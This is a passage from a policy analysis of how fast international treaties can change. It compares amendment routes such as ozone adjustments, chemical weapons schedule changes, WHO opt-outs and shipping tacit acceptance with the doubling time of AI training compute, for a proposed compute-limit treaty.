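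Some efficiency gains would be hard to police even among members, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with very little equipment. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may continue despite a ban, such as new ways to prompt an existing model, which can improve its results without further training. Their technical body would test models from the monitored range to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and would adjust the limits accordingly.

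Existing models could also do some of the forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a serious problem, but the newest models have made that judgement out of date. A research ban drafted today would also have to cover what people ask existing models to do, which is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

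Governments are most likely to need an amendment when something the treaty doesn't cover is growing quickly. HFCs, for example, spread as substitutes for the gases that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. A limit on training compute could similarly encourage developers to spend more compute on each answer a model gives, which the limit would not count. If regulating that use required an amendment, the treaty would do little to slow its growth while governments ratified the amendment.

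## Which routes are faster than ratification, and what do they give up?

The fastest ways to change a treaty without waiting for ratifications have taken between four and eight months. The training compute of the largest AI models doubles about every five months, so only the quickest of these routes took less time than one doubling. Most of the fast routes cover a narrow range of changes, and some let governments weaken a rule as quickly as they can tighten it. They also don't speed up the negotiations before adoption, when governments that expect to lose from a new rule have the best chance of stopping it.

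### Four routes without ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its limits through "adjustments", which bind every party without ratification. Adjustments to three of the protocol's annexes, adopted on 7 December 1995, entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). That took eight months, less than half as long as the protocol's fastest amendment.

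Six of those eight months were a fixed waiting period after the UN notified governments. The parties can choose a different period when they adopt an adjustment, under the rule quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Another adjustment, adopted in Quito on 9 November 2018, entered into force for Canada on 21 June 2019, a little over seven months later, according to the Government of Canada's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019).

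Adjustments can change the size and timing of cuts in gases the protocol already controls, and can change the ratings of how much each gas damages the ozone layer. They can't add a new gas, which is why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment. The *Montreal Protocol* also requires governments to receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. With the standard waiting period, a new proposal takes at least a year to become law, even if nobody objects.

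The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what inspectors monitor. On 27 November 2019 its parties added four entries, including the Novichok nerve agents, and the changes entered into force for all parties on 7 June 2020, according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. The changes took 193 days to enter into force, and 180 of those days were a fixed waiting period.

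The whole process leading to the new rule took much longer, about 27 months. It began with a Novichok attack in England in March 2018, according to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia at first objected to the proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. It changed its position after other states agreed to add further chemicals that Russia had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

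The slow start did less harm than it might have, because the convention already banned the use of any chemical as a weapon, listed or not. According to Chemistry World, listing the new agents gave inspectors the right to monitor them and the chemicals used to make them. There is no similar general ban that would still apply if a compute limit became outdated.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. Members adopted a set of amendments on 1 June 2024, and the organisation formally notified members of them on 19 September. Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or make reservations, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, 1.3 years after adoption, for members that had not rejected them.

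This route can change almost anything in the regulations. The 2024 amendments, for example, created a new level of health alert and a new committee. They would have taken a year longer if members had not cut the waiting period after notification from 24 months to 12 in 2022. The same members chose ordinary ratification for the Pandemic Agreement, which they negotiated at the same time.

Rules on safety at sea offer the clearest comparison between the old method and a faster one. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in six different years between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties to enter into force, and none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included all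 these amendments.

Most of the technical rules in the new 1974 convention change by "tacit acceptance". An amendment enters into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments have since amended the convention dozens of times. The membership and subject were much the same as under the previous convention, so the new procedure probably explains most of the improvement.

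The IMO puts the usual delay at 18 to 24 months, but it can be longer. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) lists one amendment from May 2014 that entered into force for the United Kingdom in January 2016, after 19 months. One from May 2016 and two from June 2017 entered into force together on 1 January 2020, after 43 and 31 months respectively. Governments probably grouped these three under a common start date, which helps shipowners plan, but the wait made tacit acceptance slower in these cases than ratification was for the Kigali Amendment.

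### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

States can also begin to follow a treaty while they wait for ratifications. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty or part of one applies provisionally if its text provides for this or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way.

A 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining is a well-known example of provisional application. It changed how states would carry out part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was due to enter into force on 16 November that year. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July. The agreement provided for provisional application from 16 November if it was not yet in force. States therefore began to apply it less than four months after adoption, although it took two years to enter into force, in July 1996.

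States that had consented to the agreement's adoption had to apply it provisionally unless they opted out in writing. According to the United Nations, 113 of the 153 acts of provisional application that governments registered in 1994 were for this agreement. Legal research cited by the UN found that only about 3 per cent of treaties registered since 1945 had used provisional application.

The main weakness is that a state can end provisional application just by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. Article 25 sets no notice period. In 1962 one of the drafters, the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting states end provisional application with six months' notice if entry into force was unreasonably delayed, but withdrew the idea after colleagues expressed doubts, according to the UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention*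 (2013). If a compute limit applied only provisionally, a government could let its companies restart banned training runs almost immediately, unless the treaty set its own notice period.

Domestic law is another obstacle. If a constitution requires parliament to approve a treaty before the government takes on its obligations, calling the obligations provisional doesn't remove that requirement. The 1994 agreement dealt with this by letting states opt out and requiring the others to apply it only in accordance with their own laws.

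A government in that position can ask parliament first, which loses most of the time saved, or apply only the parts that existing law allows. Partial application might achieve very little for a compute limit, since a government would usually need a new law to restrain private companies.

### The delays measured in doublings of training compute

The next table shows how many times training compute would double during each delay today, at the current rate of one doubling every 5.2 months. It doesn't measure how fast AI was growing when these changes took place.

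| Route and case | Adopted | Took effect | Delay (months) | Doublings of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional application (seabed mining) | 28 July 1994 | 16 November 1994 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Schedule change (chemical weapons) | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Adjustment (ozone layer) | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019, for Canada | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Adjustment (ozone layer) | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
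| Opt-out amendment (health regulations) | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| Tacit acceptance (safety at sea) | 22 May 2014 | 1 January 2016, for the UK | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Tacit acceptance (safety at sea) | 15 June 2017 | 1 January 2020, for the UK | 30.6 | 5.9 |

Only provisional application took less than one doubling time. The schedule change and the two adjustments took between one and two, and the other routes took three or more. The Kigali Amendment's delay lasted about five.

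If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would double every nine months, and the schedule change and both adjustments would also take less than one doubling. Effective compute, which includes better algorithms, doubles about every three months at the central rate, which is less time than any route in the table takes.

A treaty on AI could be faster than these examples, because most of the delay in the quickest cases was a waiting period the drafters chose. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had required a wait of 30 days instead of 180, its schedule change would have taken about six weeks. The practical minimum would then depend on how long governments and companies need to prepare.

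Shortening the wait after adoption wouldn't reduce the time before adoption, which was the larger part of the delay for the chemical weapons change. From the 2018 attack to entry into force, that change took as long as training compute takes to double five times. The Kigali Amendment took about the same time counting only from its adoption.

### The case for a slow procedure

A rule that is hard to change is also hard to weaken, so a promise to keep it is more credible. This matters most when compliance is difficult to reverse. Suppose a government dismantles its largest chip clusters because its rival has agreed to a compute limit. If the parties could raise the limit within a few months, the rival might gain a lead before the first country could rebuild. A government that fears this may refuse to dismantle anything, so a fast amendment procedure could prevent an agreement.

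Fast routes make rules easier to relax. The 2018 ozone adjustment let the parties permit some production or consumption of a group of gases in developed countries, as an exception to a limit of zero. The exception may have been sensible, but it took effect as quickly as a new restriction would have.

Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule as a protection against such relaxation. They point out that states have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have instead adapted it through conferences every five years. They also worry about the opposite mistake, that overzealous officials will impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

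The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker for a numerical limit. A promise not to acquire nuclear weapons means much the same today as it did when the treaty entered into force in 1970, but a fixed compute limit allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. Requiring consensus prevents a majority from voting to change the number, but the limit still becomes less effective over time.

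Stable rules, including numerical ones, also help companies plan, because they know when a rule will apply and how long it will last. But they can also plan around a limit that changes on a known timetable, so predictability is more a reason to avoid sudden changes than to avoid all changes.

### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

One proposed compromise would let governments lower a compute limit easily but raise it only with broad agreement. Governments could then keep the limit effective without making it easy to weaken.

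The 30-day emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues can tighten the limit for everyone. Some existing treaties have a milder version. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, any party may adopt stricter measures than the protocol requires, but those measures bind only that party, and its competitors can keep using the old limit.

A stronger version might let either the United States or China lower the limit alone but require both to agree to raise it. A lower limit would rarely hurt both countries equally. If American companies gained more from training runs near the limit, China could cut it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and lose little, and the United States could not reverse the cut without China's consent. A cut made by mistake would be just as hard to undo. Before joining, each government would have to consider the worst use the other could make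 of this power.

Governments may dispute a costly rule that is about to take effect without their individual consent, as they did over shipping emissions. In April 2025, IMO members approved the text of a "net-zero framework", which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. They planned to adopt it that October under tacit acceptance, which takes at least 16 months.

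At the October meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed an "explicit" procedure instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Governments would then have had to accept the rule individually. The shipping association BIMCO expected the rule to start much later under this procedure, if it took effect at all (*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting*, 2025). Some of the fixed dates in the text could also have passed before the rule entered into force.

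Members never voted on which procedure to use. They voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's proposal to adjourn for a year, according to World Ports' *IMO* (2025). On 4 December 2026 members postponed adoption again, although most supported the framework's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

The delay also weakened the proposal. After opposition mainly from oil-producing countries, members approved a new outline as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline leaves the new emissions targets open and would let companies comply by investing in cleaner shipping, so a company that missed its target could earn a return. The measures can't start before 2029, two years later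 than planned.

Members approved the original text twenty months ago, which is already longer than the minimum wait under tacit acceptance. Cost was one objection, and some governments also doubted that a pollution treaty was the right place for a fund that collects money from ships. But the case suggests that opponents have a stronger reason to fight an amendment's adoption when it can take effect quickly afterward.

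It also suggests that contentious amendments could take longer than the delays in the table. Most amendments that use tacit acceptance are uncontroversial, according to BIMCO, and the quickest changes in other treaties were also fairly easy for governments to accept. A large cut in permitted training compute might meet the same kind of resistance as the shipping rule, whatever the formal procedure.

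Governments could make unequal rules more acceptable by limiting what the easy route can do. For example, a technical body might lower the limit only enough to cancel out measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would keep the rule as strict as originally agreed. But the parties would argue about the measurement, because each government would have a reason to prefer the estimate that suited its own companies. After one year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 7.7 × 10^23 if efficiency were estimated to have grown 1.3-fold, but to about 6 × 10^22 if the estimate were 16-fold.

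Parties can also agree on reductions in advance, as the Kigali Amendment does for HFCs. The limit would then fall on schedule unless the parties agreed to stop it, so a government could no longer weaken the rule by blocking every decision. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell to a third of its level each year would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. If efficiency tripled each year, the most capable legal model would stay about as capable.

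If a limit falls to a third of its previous value each year but efficiency grows only 1.3-fold a year, the limit would be about five times stricter in effect after two years. If efficiency grew 16-fold a year, the limit would be 28 times looser, compared with 256 times looser for a fixed limit. The schedule can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because the falling limit stays closer to its original effect than a fixed one as long as efficiency grows more than about 1.7-fold a year.

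A schedule also lets governments see the likely cost before they join, though some would refuse because of it. Payments can help persuade them to join, as the London Amendment's fund did for developing countries. The shipping framework also included a fund for developing countries, but that didn't persuade the oil producers.

### Silence, opt-outs and domestic law

Tacit acceptance treats silence as consent, but a government may stay silent because it has too few officials to study every amendment. Its country can then be bound by a rule that its parliament never discussed. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol leave states even less choice, because a party can't opt out of one without leaving the protocol. States accepted this when they joined, but they couldn't know which changes would follow.

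The right to opt out protects consent better, but it can divide the membership. Eleven of the 197 parties to the health regulations, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The members' 2022 decision to shorten the opt-out deadline to ten months probably contributed, since that is not long for a parliament to consider an international agreement.

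The other four rejections were mainly political. The United States helped start the revision with proposals in January 2022, then rejected the result under a new president. The South Centre considers such rejections misguided. Because of the rejections, the organisation could declare the new level of health alert while some of its largest members do not recognise it.

Opt-outs can accumulate over several amendments. The Stockholm Convention restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, and its parties need not accept additions to its list. By one count of 20 added chemicals, China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. The same pattern would do more damage to a compute limit, because developers could move their training runs to whichever country had kept the highest limit.

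Even without opt-outs, the date an amendment takes effect can differ between countries. The changes to the chemical weapons schedules were due to enter into force for all parties in June 2020, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, which had helped to propose them. Canada may have needed the extra eight months to change its domestic rules.

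A compute limit would raise a similar problem each time it changed. If a national law contains the original number, the new limit may not bind companies until parliament amends that law. If the law refers to whatever limit the treaty currently sets, the new limit applies automatically, but foreign governments or international officials can change what is legal without a vote in parliament. Some constitutions may not allow this, and a company that had to abandon an expensive training run would have good reason to challenge the change in court.

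Parliaments could reduce that risk by approving a range in advance. For example, a law might accept any limit between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP that the treaty's technical body chose. If the limit started at the top of that range and efficiency tripled each year, the body could lower it to offset about two years of progress before it needed parliaments to approve a lower range. At the 16-fold rate, the limit would reach the bottom of the range in ten months.
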